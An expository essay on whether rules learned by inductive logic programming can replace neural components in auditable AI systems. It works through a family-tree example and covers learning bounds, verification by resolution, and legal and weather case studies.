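# Whether symbolic programs learned from examples can replace neural components in auditable AI systems

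## How a program is learned from examples, and what an audit asks of it

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a branch of machine learning that produces logic programs, which are sets of if-then rules and facts from which a computer derives conclusions by proof. The learner works from labelled examples, often only a few, and a background theory (also called "background knowledge") of facts and rules that a person wrote before learning began. Stephen Muggleton founded the field in 1991, and by 1992 researchers were using it to relate the chemical structure of drugs to their activity. A person can read the learned program, unlike the numerical weights in which neural networks, the dominant form of machine learning today, store what they have learned.

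The difference matters for any system that must be open to audit, meaning that someone other than its builder can examine what it does, why, and whether it meets stated requirements. Some researchers want learned programs to replace neural components in such systems, even the components that interpret images. Others would keep the networks and examine them directly. A third group uses a network to turn raw input into symbols and leaves the reasoning to logical rules. Judging between these approaches requires knowing how a program is learned and what an auditor could do with it.

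### Facts, rules and proof

A fact is a statement about named things. The fact father(jake,alice) means that Jake is Alice's father. The word in front of the bracket is a predicate, a named property or relation. A rule has a head and a body, and the sign between them reads "if":

```
parent(X,Y) :- father(X,Y).
parent(X,Y) :- mother(X,Y).
```

Capital letters are variables and can stand for anyone. Two rules with the same head are alternatives, so under these rules X is a parent of Y if X is Y's father or mother. A comma between conditions in a rule's body means "and".

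The example throughout is a small family described by 21 facts, ten about fathers and eleven about mothers. The facts come from *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018), which used them to test how well people follow learned programs. Jake and Matilda have two children, Alice and John. Alice and Bill have Ted and Megan, and John and Mary have Harry and Susan. Mary has another son, Andy, whose father is not recorded. Ted and Jill have Bob and Jane, and Harry and Liz have Sam and Jo.

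To prove parent(alice,ted), the computer looks for a rule whose head matches, substitutes alice for X and ted for Y, and tries to prove the body. The first rule requires father(alice,ted), which is not among the facts. The second requires mother(alice,ted), which is among them, so the proof is complete. When every attempt at a proof fails, ILP systems usually treat the statement as false, a convention called the closed-world assumption. The program therefore treats parent(john,andy) as false on this tree, whether John is not Andy's father or the fact was left out of the data.

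### The learning task

Cropper and Dumančić (2022), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, give the standard definition. The learner receives a background theory B, a set E+ of positive examples (statements that ought to come out true) and a set E− of negative examples (statements that ought not to). It has to find a hypothesis H, itself a logic program, such that

- B ∪ H ⊨ e for every e in E+, and
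- B ∪ H ⊭ e for every e in E−.

The sign ⊨ means "entails", and B and H entail e if e holds in every situation where all of B and H hold. A hypothesis is complete if it meets the first condition and consistent if it meets the second. Both conditions apply to B and H together because the facts about Jake and Alice are in B, and H alone explains nothing about them.

*Reason Popper-ly* (2026) still uses this definition unchanged to learn a table of facts about how relations combine, and a computer then checks a large language model's reasoning steps against that table. Practitioners do relax the requirement of a perfect fit, because real examples include mislabelled ones. Aleph, an older and widely used learner, scores a hypothesis by the number of positive examples it covers minus the number of negative examples it covers, where "covers" means "entails, given B". *Explaining Weather Bulletins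 via ILP* (2026) attaches a penalty to each example, so the learner can leave a doubtful one unexplained and incur the penalty instead.

For the family, let B be the 21 facts plus the two rules for parent, and let the target be grandparent. Two positives and two negatives will do:

| | Examples |
|---|---|
| E+ | grandparent(jake,harry), grandparent(alice,bob) |
| E− | grandparent(jake,alice), grandparent(bill,harry) |

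### Generate, test and prune

Learners differ in how they search for H. Popper's method is the easiest to follow. Cropper and Morel (2020) named the system after the philosopher Karl Popper in *Learning programs by learning from failures* because it works by refuting hypotheses. It generates a candidate program and tests it against the examples. If the candidate fails, Popper uses how it failed to rule out a family of related programs, then generates another candidate from those that remain. It tries candidates in order of increasing size, as *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022) describes, so no successful program is shorter than the first one it finds.

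Suppose that the loop begins with this candidate:

```
grandparent(X,Y) :- parent(X,Z).
```

The candidate rule makes anyone who has a child a grandparent of everyone, because Y does not occur in its body. Datalog, a restricted logic language, forbids such rules, but Popper allows them unless the user rules them out. The candidate covers both positive examples, since Jake and Alice have children, but it is too general because it also covers both negatives, since Jake and Bill have children. Any more general program would cover the same negatives, so the learner discards all of the candidate's generalisations, including every program that adds other rules to this one. It can still consider more specific versions.

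Another candidate of the same length is

```
grandparent(X,Y) :- parent(X,Y).
```

This candidate misses both positives, because Jake is not a parent of Harry and Alice is not a parent of Bob. It is too specific, and adding conditions could only make it cover fewer pairs, so the learner rules out its specialisations, such as the rule with the body parent(X,Y), parent(Y,Z). The candidate also covers the negative (jake,alice), since Jake is a parent of Alice. The learner therefore rules out its generalisations too, including the two-rule program that counts both parents and parents' parents as grandparents.

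At three atoms, counting the head, the loop reaches

```
grandparent(X,Y) :- parent(X,Z), parent(Z,Y).
```

This rule covers (jake,harry) through John and (alice,bob) through Ted. It covers neither negative example, so the learner returns it. Applied to the whole tree, the rule yields 16 grandparent pairs, including the two the learner had already seen. Jake and Matilda have four grandchildren each, and Bill, Alice, John and Mary have two each.

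Pruning of this kind never discards a correct program. Cropper and Morel compare programs by their text. In their sense, one rule is more general than another if some substitution for its variables turns it into a part of the other. The body parent(X,Z) is a part of the body parent(X,Z), parent(Z,Y), so the shorter rule is more general, and anything that follows from the longer rule also follows from the shorter one. If a program entails a false conclusion, then, so does every generalisation of it, and if it misses a true conclusion, so does every specialisation. Comparing programs by everything they entail would be a finer test, but no algorithm can do this in all cases. Morel (2023), in *Inductive Logic Programming as Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, likens the procedure to an empirical science in which one failed experiment rules out a whole class of theories.

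Without pruning, the search quickly becomes unmanageable. Cropper and Morel give a formula for the maximum number of hypotheses. Applied to the family example, with three variables, one head predicate, parent as the only body predicate and at most two conditions in a body, it gives 405 possible rules. If a program may contain up to two rules, there are 82,215 possible programs. Allowing father and mother in the bodies as well raises that number above 5.7 million. In two of their experiments, the space held roughly a million rules and 10^16 rules, respectively.

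### Language bias

The numbers just given depend on limits that someone chose on which predicates may appear and how many variables, conditions and rules are allowed. These limits are called the language bias. Every ILP system needs one because the unrestricted space is infinite, but systems differ in how the user expresses it. In the basic form of Popper, the user specifies only which predicates may appear in heads and which in bodies. Many older systems use mode declarations, which also fix the types of the arguments and how often a predicate may occur; for parent, a sensible limit is two, since a person has at most two parents. Others use metarules, which are templates that leave only the predicate names open. The template P(A,B) :- Q(A,C), R(C,B) has the same shape as the grandparent rule, and with parent as the only body predicate, it leaves one candidate to test.

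A bias must be tight enough to make the search feasible without excluding the correct program. If the user forbids recursion (rules whose head predicate also appears in the body), a learner cannot find a general definition of "ancestor" and can only list parents, grandparents and so on to some fixed depth. *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) reports the opposite problem in Popper. Learning one program for a whole task would have required such a broad background theory and such a flexible bias that the search would have grown too large. The researchers instead drew up an ordered list of smaller targets and added each learned rule to the background theory before learning the next.

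The bias can also settle what the examples leave open. Suppose the user had allowed father in the bodies. Then a second rule of the same length fits all four examples:

```
grandparent(X,Y) :- parent(X,Z), father(Z,Y).
```

In both positives the person in the middle, John or Ted, happens to be a man. This rule defines grandparents on the father's side, and on the tree it yields 12 pairs instead of 16, leaving out Jake and Matilda as grandparents of Ted and Megan, who descend from them through Alice. A learner that looks for the shortest program has no reason to prefer either rule. The negatives matter just as much. If (bill,harry) is removed and a fourth variable is allowed, the body parent(Z,Y), parent(W,Z) also fits, which makes all seventeen people grandparents of anyone who has a grandparent, for a total of 136 pairs. An auditor who receives only the finished program can't see these alternatives,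 so the examples and the bias settings should be filed with it.

### Predicate invention

So far the background theory contained a definition of parent. Take it away, leaving only the facts about fathers and mothers, and a learner confined to those two predicates needs four rules for grandparent: father of a father, father of a mother, mother of a mother, mother of a father. For great-grandparent it needs eight. Some learners can shorten this by predicate invention, the introduction of a new predicate that neither the user nor the examples supplied. The result looks like this:

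```
grandparent(A,B) :- inv1(A,C), inv1(C,B).
inv1(A,B) :- mother(A,B).
inv1(A,B) :- father(A,B).
```

Muggleton and colleagues define an invention as a predicate that the hypothesis defines but the background theory does not. Here inv1 is the invention. Invention saves more atoms as the concept gets deeper, shrinking the grandparent program from 12 atoms to 7 and the great-grandparent program from 32 to 8. It also works outside family relations. *Neuro-Logic Lifelong Learning* (2025) gives the example of a learner that has only zero and the successor relation (one number following another) and invents a predicate succ2 to help define even numbers.

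Metagol, which searches with metarules, invents predicates automatically, whereas ILASP3 needs the user to specify in advance the number and types of an invented predicate's arguments. In either case the predicate's name is not descriptive, so a reader of the program above has to work out that inv1 means "parent". This is easy here but may not be in a program about loans or tumours.

### Other learners, and neural networks

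The kind of ILP described so far has several relatives. Answer set learners, such as the FastLAS2 system used in *Explaining Weather Bulletins via ILP*, produce programs that may have one solution, several or none. These programs handle exceptions well, as in "birds fly unless they are penguins", so a new fact can overturn an old conclusion. Probabilistic learners attach probabilities to facts or rules, so a query returns a degree of belief, whereas the family program returns true or false. Rule-list learners generally work on a table with one row per case and produce an ordered list of if-then tests, where the first match decides the result. These lists are easy to read, but they do not chain relations between individuals as the grandparent rule does. ∂ILP searches for rules using the training methods of neural networks and allows a statement to be partly true.

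Cropper and Dumančić contrast a neural network with an ILP learner on a toy problem, predicting who is happy from four people's jobs and whether they enjoy Lego. The ILP learner returns a rule that a person is happy if they are a Lego builder and enjoy Lego. The network returns a table of numbers that weight the inputs or, with several layers, weight intermediate quantities computed from the inputs. It produces an answer by multiplying, adding and passing the results from layer to layer. An auditor can look up any weight, but a single weight usually doesn't correspond to a condition in the problem's own terms.

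### What an auditor needs

Some audit requirements are already law. Article 11 of the European Union's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) requires the provider of a high-risk system to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market. Under Annex IV, this documentation must include the general logic of the system and its algorithms. Article 12 requires that high-risk systems be able to log events automatically over their lifetime. Both articles bind providers once the act's rules for high-risk systems apply, and neither prescribes a particular kind of model.

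To use a system's documentation and logs, an auditor must be able to trace a single decision, predict the system's behaviour on new cases, check whether it meets a requirement, find a fault, and correct it. The family program can illustrate each of these tasks.

Tracing an output means finding the rules and facts that produced it. To prove grandparent(jake,harry), the computer first tries Alice as the person between Jake and Harry, finds that she is not Harry's parent, then tries John and succeeds. The finished proof consists of the grandparent rule, the first rule for parent (used twice), and the facts father(jake,john) and father(john,harry). These are actual steps of the computation, so no one has to construct a plausible explanation afterwards.

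An auditor can also use the program to predict results for untested cases without running it. For example, if Megan had a daughter, Bill and Alice would each gain a grandchild, and no one else would.

A requirement concerns all cases of some kind, and it can often take the form of a rule without a head, meaning that the conditions in its body must never hold together. Cropper and Dumančić give one from banking:

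```
:- lend(A,B), parent_company(A,C), parent_company(B,C).
```

An audit might require that two companies with the same owner never lend to each other. For a fixed, finite set of companies, a computer can test this against every pair. Guaranteeing it for all possible inputs is harder, and the difficulty depends on the logic language. A computer can always decide whether a Datalog program yields a given conclusion, but no general procedure can do this for programs that also build structured objects such as lists. Readable rules therefore don't guarantee that every requirement can be checked.

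Finding a fault means tracing a wrong output to the part that caused it. Suppose the learner had returned the father's-side rule, and Jake complains that the system does not recognise Ted as his grandson. The proof succeeds at parent(jake,alice) but fails at father(alice,ted), so the fault is in that one condition of the rule. If Jake had complained about Andy instead, the rule would have been sound, and any error would be in the facts. Changing the word father to parent in the failed condition corrects the rule. This adds the four missing pairs and removes none, which anyone can confirm by listing the pairs before and after.

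Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, makes a similar demand on behalf of the person affected by a decision. European rules proposed at the time were meant to let people contest algorithmic decisions. Lipton argues that an explanation can help them do this only if it rests on propositions that could turn out false, and if there is a natural way to dispute those propositions and change the decision if they are false. The proof about Ted meets both conditions, while a list of influential input features probably wouldn't meet either.

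### Reading the parts and running the whole

"Interpretable" covers at least two properties, and a model can have one without the other. Lipton calls a model decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. He calls it simulatable if a person can take the input and the model and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation to the output.

Small logic programs suggest that a model can be simulatable without being decomposable, although *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) ranks simulatability above decomposability and holds that a simulatable model is always decomposable. Muggleton and colleagues prepared a version of the family program in which father and mother were renamed q1 and q2 and two-letter strings replaced the people. A patient reader can work out every answer of that program by hand and still have no idea what q1 means, and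 the same problem arises with an invented predicate.

Every rule in a two-thousand-rule program may be clear, yet nobody can hold the whole program in mind. Lipton concludes that rule-based systems are not inherently interpretable, and that an unwieldy rule list could be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) makes the same point about very large numbers of simple rules. Researchers who want simulatable models therefore cap their size; *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, limits the depth of its decision trees. Choosing the right cap requires measuring interpretability, and there is no agreed way to do that. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used a survey, in which respondents answered multiple-choice questions about a formula's output to test simulatability,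 and questions about how the formula behaves when one variable moves within a range to test decomposability.

Lipton suggests two kinds of simulatability, one for the size of the model and one for the computation behind a single output, because a decision tree's total size can grow much faster than the path any one case takes through it. The distinction suits logic programs particularly well, since a program can be enormous while the proof of a given conclusion takes five lines. An auditor who can read the predicates in those five lines can easily trace a decision or find the fault behind a particular wrong answer, at almost any program size. Predicting what a large program will do with an unfamiliar case is harder, because the auditor has to know which of the two thousand rules might apply. Correcting a rule is also harder, because the auditor first has to know which other conclusions depend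 on it.

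## The case for replacing neural components with learned programs

The proposal to build safe AI systems from logical learners is more than twenty years old. Learning agents are programs that act on their own and change their behaviour with experience. *Safe Learning Agents? Logic-Based Agents!*, a paper from the spring symposium *Safe Learning Agents* (AAAI, 2002), called such an agent safe if people can predict and analyse the behaviour it learns. The paper considered reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, a poor candidate because it relies on behaviour emerging from training. It instead recommended inductive logic programming (ILP) together with explanation-based learning, which generalises from the proof of a solved case.

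A learner that used logic could still be unreliable. Another symposium paper tested Blackbox, a planning program that used an early ILP system called FOIL to learn rules for guiding its search. Blackbox solved far fewer problems when it had to apply its rules almost as soon as it had learned them.

Cropper, Dumančić and Muggleton (2020) argue in *Turning 30* that inductive logic programming (ILP) shows promise in addressing three common complaints about machine learning: it generalises poorly, people cannot interpret it, and it needs many examples. People can read ILP's hypotheses, the background theory lets it learn from a few examples and often from one, and a learner can store a program and reuse it in a later task. Cropper and his co-authors concede that a suitable background theory can be difficult and expensive to obtain.

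The school's best early evidence came from chemistry. In the 1990s, Muggleton's group at Oxford and cancer researchers in London used an ILP system called Progol to predict which compounds cause genetic mutations. On the main set of 188 compounds, Progol was as accurate as linear regression. On 44 others, which earlier researchers had set aside because regression could not predict them, Progol reached 85.7% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for regression. It used a single rule, which chemists judged to be a new warning sign for mutagenic compounds.

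Cynthia Rudin's 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* similarly argues for replacing opaque models with interpretable ones. People often explain an opaque model with a simpler one that approximates its decisions. Rudin objects that the simpler model must sometimes disagree with the original, because otherwise nobody would need the original. Someone who contests a decision could then be disputing reasons that had no part in it. She also denies that opaque models are generally more accurate on tabular data with meaningful columns. Her best-known example is a list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences. It predicted rearrest in Florida data about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending.

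Rudin's argument supports interpretable models in general, including rule lists, scoring sheets and even some specially designed neural networks. The case for choosing logic programs among them depends on what they offer an auditor that the others do not.

### Stating requirements before learning

*Safety Properties of Inductive Logic Programming* (Leech, Schoots and Skalse, 2020) is the most systematic comparison of inductive logic programming (ILP) with deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. The paper calls a system safe when its goals are correctly specified, it acts robustly on them, and people have assurance of both. The comparison covers six properties: ease of specification, robustness to changes in the input, control over inductive bias, verification, editing and transparency.

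Specification is convenient in ILP because a user can write a requirement into the background theory. Take the requirement that nobody is their own grandparent:

```
:- grandparent(X,X).
```

If the background theory rules out anyone being their own grandparent, a candidate program that implies otherwise contradicts it. Leech and colleagues call a model M weakly consistent if it does not contradict the background theory B (B ∧ M ⊭ False), and strongly consistent if there is still no contradiction after adding the positive examples E+ (B ∧ M ∧ E+ ⊭ False). A learner that enforces consistency treats it as a hard limit. Deep learning mostly uses soft limits, where the engineer adds a penalty for violations to the loss, and training can then trade some violations for better accuracy elsewhere. Hard limits are computationally impractical for networks with millions of parameters.

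The guarantee weakens in several kinds of ILP. A learner that tolerates mislabelled examples can also violate requirements that the user expresses through examples. Probabilistic learners can violate even weak consistency, and an incomplete search can miss a program that satisfies every requirement. Some requirements are also hard to write in logic. In computer vision, learned concepts outperformed hand-coded ones. Leech and colleagues doubt that anyone could fully encode human values, which vary between people and depend on context.

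### When the examples change

Robustness here means that a small change in the training data produces only a small change in the learned program. ILP handles changes in wording well. Renaming a predicate or repeating an example leaves the result the same, although the order of the examples can affect which program Metagol finds first. But Leech and colleagues warn that a change in meaning, such as negating a single example, can completely change the output.

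The family program shows how this happens. Suppose someone enters grandparent(jake,alice) as a positive example by mistake. Under the earlier limits of three variables, two conditions and two rules, no single rule fits the examples any longer. The shortest program that does is

```
grandparent(X,Y) :- parent(X,Y).
grandparent(X,Y) :- parent(X,Z), parent(Z,Y).
```

This program counts every parent as a grandparent. It yields 37 pairs on the tree, where the correct program yields 16.

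Leech and colleagues propose to measure how similar two programs are by how often they agree on randomly drawn cases. Seventeen people form 289 ordered pairs, counting each person paired with themselves, and the two programs agree on 268 of them, or about 93%, so the error looks small by this measure. Most of that agreement comes from pairs that neither program accepts. Of the 37 pairs that at least one program accepts, both accept 16. When the relation is rare, agreement among accepted pairs gives an auditor a better measure of how much one bad label matters.

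Neural networks often tolerate small changes in their inputs, but an adversary can craft a small change that produces a wrong answer.

ILP also gives users more control over inductive bias, the assumptions that take a learner from finite examples to a general model. The user sets the language bias and can choose a system by its search order. Engineers choose a network's architecture too, but Leech and colleagues note that researchers understand much less about why training settles on one solution rather than another. However, an ILP user who tailors the language bias closely enough to the problem is practically writing the solution by hand.

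### Verifying a requirement by resolution

Verifying a program means showing that it meets a requirement in every case, including untested ones. When the requirement is written in Datalog, Leech and colleagues suggest adding its negation to the program and looking for a contradiction. If there is one, the program and the negated requirement can't both be true, so the requirement follows from the program.

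The search for a contradiction uses resolution, which matches conditions with the heads of clauses (facts and rules) as in the proof of parent(alice,ted), replacing each condition with the body of the clause it matches. The program to verify consists of the learned grandparent rule and the two rules for parent:

```
1. grandparent(X,Y) :- parent(X,Z), parent(Z,Y).
2. parent(X,Y) :- father(X,Y).
3. parent(X,Y) :- mother(X,Y).
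```

Suppose the requirement is that the program must recognise every mother's mother as a grandparent:

```
grandparent(X,Y) :- mother(X,Z), mother(Z,Y).
```

If the requirement were false, there would be three people for whom the body holds and the head does not. Call them a, b and c, and assume nothing else about them. The negated requirement is then

```
4. mother(a,b).
5. mother(b,c).
6. :- grandparent(a,c).
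```

Resolution starts from clause 6 and proceeds as follows:

| Clause used | What remains |
|---|---|
| Rule 1, with X = a and Y = c | `:- parent(a,Z), parent(Z,c).` |
| Rule 3, on the first condition | `:- mother(a,Z), parent(Z,c).` |
| Fact 4, with Z = b | `:- parent(b,c).` |
| Rule 3 | `:- mother(b,c).` |
| Fact 5 | nothing |

An empty clause is a contradiction, so the requirement holds. Because a, b and c could be anyone, the proof covers every possible family, and it does not use the 21 facts about Jake's relatives.

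The same check catches the faulty rule that recognises grandparents only on the father's side. With that rule in place of rule 1, resolution stops at `:- father(b,c).` because no clause matches, and the alternative route through rule 2 also fails. The auditor then knows that the requirement does not follow and has a counterexample, in which `a` is the grandmother of `c` on the mother's side, through `b`. Matilda, Alice and Ted are such a case on the tree.

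An auditor checks a prohibition, such as the rule that nobody is their own grandparent, by testing it against a fixed set of facts, as with the ban on lending between companies with the same owner. Resolution cannot derive the prohibition from ordinary rules, because those rules can only add facts. The family tree passes this test, but another family would need its own check.

The example took five steps because the program is tiny. Leech and colleagues point out that verification is NP-hard for both logic programs and neural networks, so no known method is fast in every case. For instance, a rule with many variables can have exponentially many combinations of matches to check. They nevertheless claim that verifying a learned program is often easy in practice. Some requirements outside Datalog can also be checked, though the time needed can grow double-exponentially.

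In 2020, methods guaranteed to determine whether a network meets a requirement could reportedly handle thousands of units, while methods that sometimes give no answer could handle about 100,000. Requirements are also harder to state for a network. "Recognise every mother's mother" can be written directly as a condition on a program, but writing it as a condition on pixels would first require defining what a mother looks like.

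### Editing one clause

Editing a learned model means changing it to have a desired property without running the learner again, preferably with as small a change as possible. In a logic program, an auditor can add or remove one clause at a time. When the desired property is a rule, adding that rule is the smallest possible edit, provided it doesn't contradict the existing rules.

The program that resulted from the mislabelled example can be repaired by deletion. Its first clause, `grandparent(X,Y) :- parent(X,Y).`, makes Jake a grandparent of his daughter Alice. Removing it leaves

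```
grandparent(X,Y) :- parent(X,Z), parent(Z,Y).
```

Deleting the clause removes all 21 parent pairs and keeps the 16 correct ones. It cannot create new pairs, because removing a clause from a program without negation never adds conclusions. The auditor should also correct the label on grandparent(jake,alice), or the learner will produce the clause again the next time someone runs it.

Leech and colleagues find no equally direct way to change a neural network. Engineers can train it further on new examples, but they have little control over what else changes.

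In their comparison, ILP is also more transparent. Predicates that people supplied have an intuitive meaning, and in one small study, participants with access to a learned program could apply a concept they had been unable to infer themselves. The learning process is also easy to follow, because each step is a symbolic operation such as dropping a condition. A user could in principle trace a rule back to the examples that led to it, but this becomes impractical when a search takes thousands of steps.

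Even so, Leech and colleagues do not recommend replacing all neural networks. They note that deep learning has taken over fields where ILP once succeeded, including chemistry, although they suspect that low investment explains part of the gap. They counted about 130 ILP researchers worldwide, compared with some 420 at a single deep learning laboratory. They consider ILP's dependence on data that is already symbolic a deeper problem. They propose using ILP to learn a specification from examples of safe and unsafe behaviour. People would check and edit the resulting rules, then give them to another learning system, which could be a neural network.

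### How many examples are enough

Learning theory offers a way to test the claim that ILP needs few examples. Let ε be the error rate one is willing to accept on new cases, δ the accepted risk that the guarantee fails, and |H| the number of programs the learner may consider. A standard bound guarantees the result if the number of examples m satisfies

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

If a program's error rate is above ε, it fits one random example with probability at most 1 − ε. It fits m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). With |H| candidate programs, the probability that at least one program with an error rate above ε fits all m examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for m gives the bound.

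For 10% error and 95% confidence, the numbers are:

| Candidate programs | Examples |
|---|---|
| 405 (one rule in the family example) | 90 |
| 1,000 | 100 |
| 82,215 (up to two rules) | 144 |
| 1,000,000 | 169 |
| 10^16 | 399 |

The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of possible programs, so going from a million programs to ten billion times as many requires only 230 more examples. This bound supports the ILP school's claim if "few" means a hundred or so. The family learner succeeded with four because someone chose them to rule out the likely mistakes, a case the bound does not cover because it assumes examples drawn at random.

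The bound also assumes that the labels are correct and that the right program is among the candidates. If parent is the only predicate available, no program can define "grandmother", however many examples the learner receives. When no candidate fits the examples perfectly, another standard bound limits the gap between each program's error on the examples and its error on new cases. For a million programs, 876 examples are enough to keep every gap within ten percentage points, again with 95% confidence.

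Learning from a single example requires stronger assumptions. *Hypothesizing an algorithm from one example* (Muggleton, 2023) describes a learner that sees only positive examples and prefers short, specific programs. Muggleton defines a program's generality as the probability that it is true of a randomly drawn case. He shows that the expected error after one example is at most 4.66 times the generality of the target program. If the target is true of fewer than one case in a hundred, the expected error is below 5%. He assumes that the example contains no errors and that the background theory is correct and complete.

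Muggleton tested the idea with a system called DeepLog and a library of 62 ready-made relations. From the single example that "alice" becomes "ECILA", DeepLog learned a five-rule program that reverses a word and puts it in capitals. Training took less than a second. The program's generality is about 1 in 7,740, which gives an expected accuracy above 99.94%.

That percentage is less impressive than it looks, because when a relation is almost never true, a program that rejects nearly everything is almost always right. A program that only memorised the word pair "alice" and "ECILA" would err just on the other true cases, so its error would be smaller than the target's generality and well within the bound. The result is convincing because the learned program handles words of any length. For the grandparent relation, the bound itself is high. Sixteen of the 289 pairs are true, a generality of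 5.5%, so the bound allows an expected error of 26%.

### Learning from court judgments

Criminal law seems well suited to learned programs, since statutes already resemble rules with exceptions. Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-LAW*, built a tool that suggests possible outcomes under the Italian Criminal Code and explains them. They translated articles of the code into rules by hand, because the law is fixed and must be exact. One of these rules defines theft by snatching:

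```
theft_snatch(R,V) :- theft(R,V,C), res_violence(R,C),
                     not person_violence(R,V).
```

An offender commits snatch theft if they steal an object and use force on the object but not on the victim. Force against the victim makes it robbery. The word "not" in this rule makes the program riskier to edit than the family program. If an auditor deleted a rule the program uses to infer violence against a person, the program would classify some robberies as snatch thefts.

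The learning component is ILASP, an answer set learner, which derived further rules from past judgments. In one example it learned that a person who slaps another causes damage:

```
damage(R,V) :- R != V, agent(R), agent(V), slap(R,V).
```

The tool marks every conclusion that depends on a rule learned from earlier judgments, because in Italy such judgments are only persuasive and do not become part of the code. An auditor can then separate what the statute requires from what the learner inferred. The tool also flags conflicts between judgments. For example, Italy's highest court classed neck pain as an illness in 2008, but a court in Bari ruled in 2022 that it was merely pain. The 2022 ruling takes precedence by date, but the 2008 ruling comes from a higher court, so the program reports a contradiction and leaves the choice to a person.

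Dovier and colleagues used around 22 judgments for each group of articles except the largest, for which they used 70. The number of candidate rules ranged from 11 to 93,996, and learning took between 0.2 seconds and about nine minutes. They do not report accuracy on judgments left out of ILASP's training examples, so the study does not show how well the learned rules predict new verdicts.

People wrote all 11 candidate rules in the theft and robbery group in advance, so ILASP only had to select among them. This comes close to the hand-coding that Leech and colleagues warn about. Generating the candidates automatically would have exceeded the computer's memory. Even 11 candidates allow 2,048 combinations, and the standard bound requires 107 randomly drawn examples to ensure at most 10% error with 95% confidence. People also had to read each judgment and encode it as facts before learning could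 begin, which Dovier and colleagues acknowledge could become a bottleneck.

### Learning from weather bulletins

*Explaining Weather Bulletins via ILP* provides the accuracy figures that the legal study lacks. Forecasters in the Italian region of Friuli Venezia Giulia consult several deep learning models, then choose an icon for each of nine locations on a map. The researchers used FastLAS2 to learn rules that would explain those choices. One rule is that the forecast for Trieste in summer is "mostly clear" if clouds cover the city for less than three hours, humidity falls in the afternoon and the morning wind blows from the east.

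The data covered 70 days, which the researchers divided into five groups of 14 days with 126 examples each. In this kind of test, the learner trains on four groups and predicts the fifth, repeating until each group has been the test set once. Average accuracy was 84% on the training days and 57% on the test days. Recall, the share of correct labels that the rules recover, fell from 84% to 32%.

Much of the loss probably occurred before learning started. The researchers took hourly atmospheric data on a fine grid at six altitudes and used conventional image analysis to turn it into facts about clouds, fronts and wind. They also extracted the icons from pictures of the bulletins. Many versions of the task needed more than 128 gigabytes of memory, so they had to average temperature and humidity across altitudes. They attribute the modest accuracy to this loss of detail and to the small datasets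 that FastLAS2 can handle, and they stress that their aim was explanation more than prediction.

However, a rule that explains the forecasters' choices should also predict them on new days, because a forecaster's reasons for choosing an icon should apply whenever the weather is similar. The learned rules fit the 56 training days well but recover only a third of the correct labels on new days, so they are more likely to describe coincidences in the training data than the forecasters' reasoning. Anyone can read the Trieste rule in a few seconds, but testing whether it reflects that reasoning would take many more days of data.

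## The case for keeping neural components and auditing them directly

The researchers in Friuli Venezia Giulia used learned rules to explain the forecasters' choices, but the forecasters still relied on deep learning models to predict the weather. People who would keep such networks argue that the networks are more accurate than programs, that many concepts have no definition short enough to read, and that searching for programs becomes unmanageable as problems grow. They add that auditors can examine a network directly by testing it and reading its internal states.

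### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar cases

Leech and colleagues judge that ILP lags far behind neural networks on almost all tasks. Networks now lead in predicting protein structure, where ILP once did well, as well as in chemistry. *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes symbolic learners as brittle and poor at handling noise. It also notes that complex non-linear boundaries between classes are hard to express in logic. A condition such as "humidity is below 60%" divides cases at a single value, so a program needs many such conditions to follow a curve.

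A less accurate program makes more wrong decisions, and being able to trace them does little to help the people affected. But Rudin denies that there is generally an accuracy gap on tabular data with meaningful columns. A good test score can also be misleading. Lipton describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Those patients did die less often, because they received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed treatment most, patients with asthma would have received less treatment, and the prediction would no longer have been accurate.

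Test data from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem with a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death, but a doctor who read the rule probably would have noticed it. An auditor could find the same fault in a network by adding asthma to a patient's record and seeing the predicted risk fall, but only if the auditor thought to try this.

Supporters of ILP also claim that programs generalise better to unfamiliar cases. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri et al., 2025) re-examined four papers that reported this advantage for programs that choose an agent's actions. After simple changes to training, neural networks generalised as well as the programs on problems outside the training distribution. The changes included using simpler networks with the same sparse observations that the programs received, and rewarding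 safer behaviour, since an agent that drives slowly can generalise better. The original results therefore reflected differences in inputs and rewards as well as the difference between programs and networks.

Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to have an advantage on some problems. They recommend benchmarks that require algorithmic constructs such as a stack (a memory that returns the most recently stored item first), because these may be hard for networks and easy to write in code.

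### Learning a rule from a few examples

Zhang and colleagues repeat the claim that ILP needs far less data than most machine learning. ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, is one way to test this. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to apply the same rule to a new grid. Language models solved very few of these tasks in the spring of 2025 and most of them by the summer of 2026. Networks can now infer an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, at least when the input is a small grid that the model can receive as numbers.

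These models and ILP learners both rely heavily on prior knowledge when they learn from a few examples. A supporter of ILP could fairly object that the models were first trained on an enormous amount of data, but DeepLog could learn from one example because it had a library of ready-made relations.

An auditor can read a symbolic learner's background theory line by line, but a network's prior knowledge is spread across its weights. A network that solves an ARC-AGI-2 task returns a grid without stating a rule. It can describe a rule if prompted, but the description may not match the computation that produced the grid.

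### Concepts without short definitions

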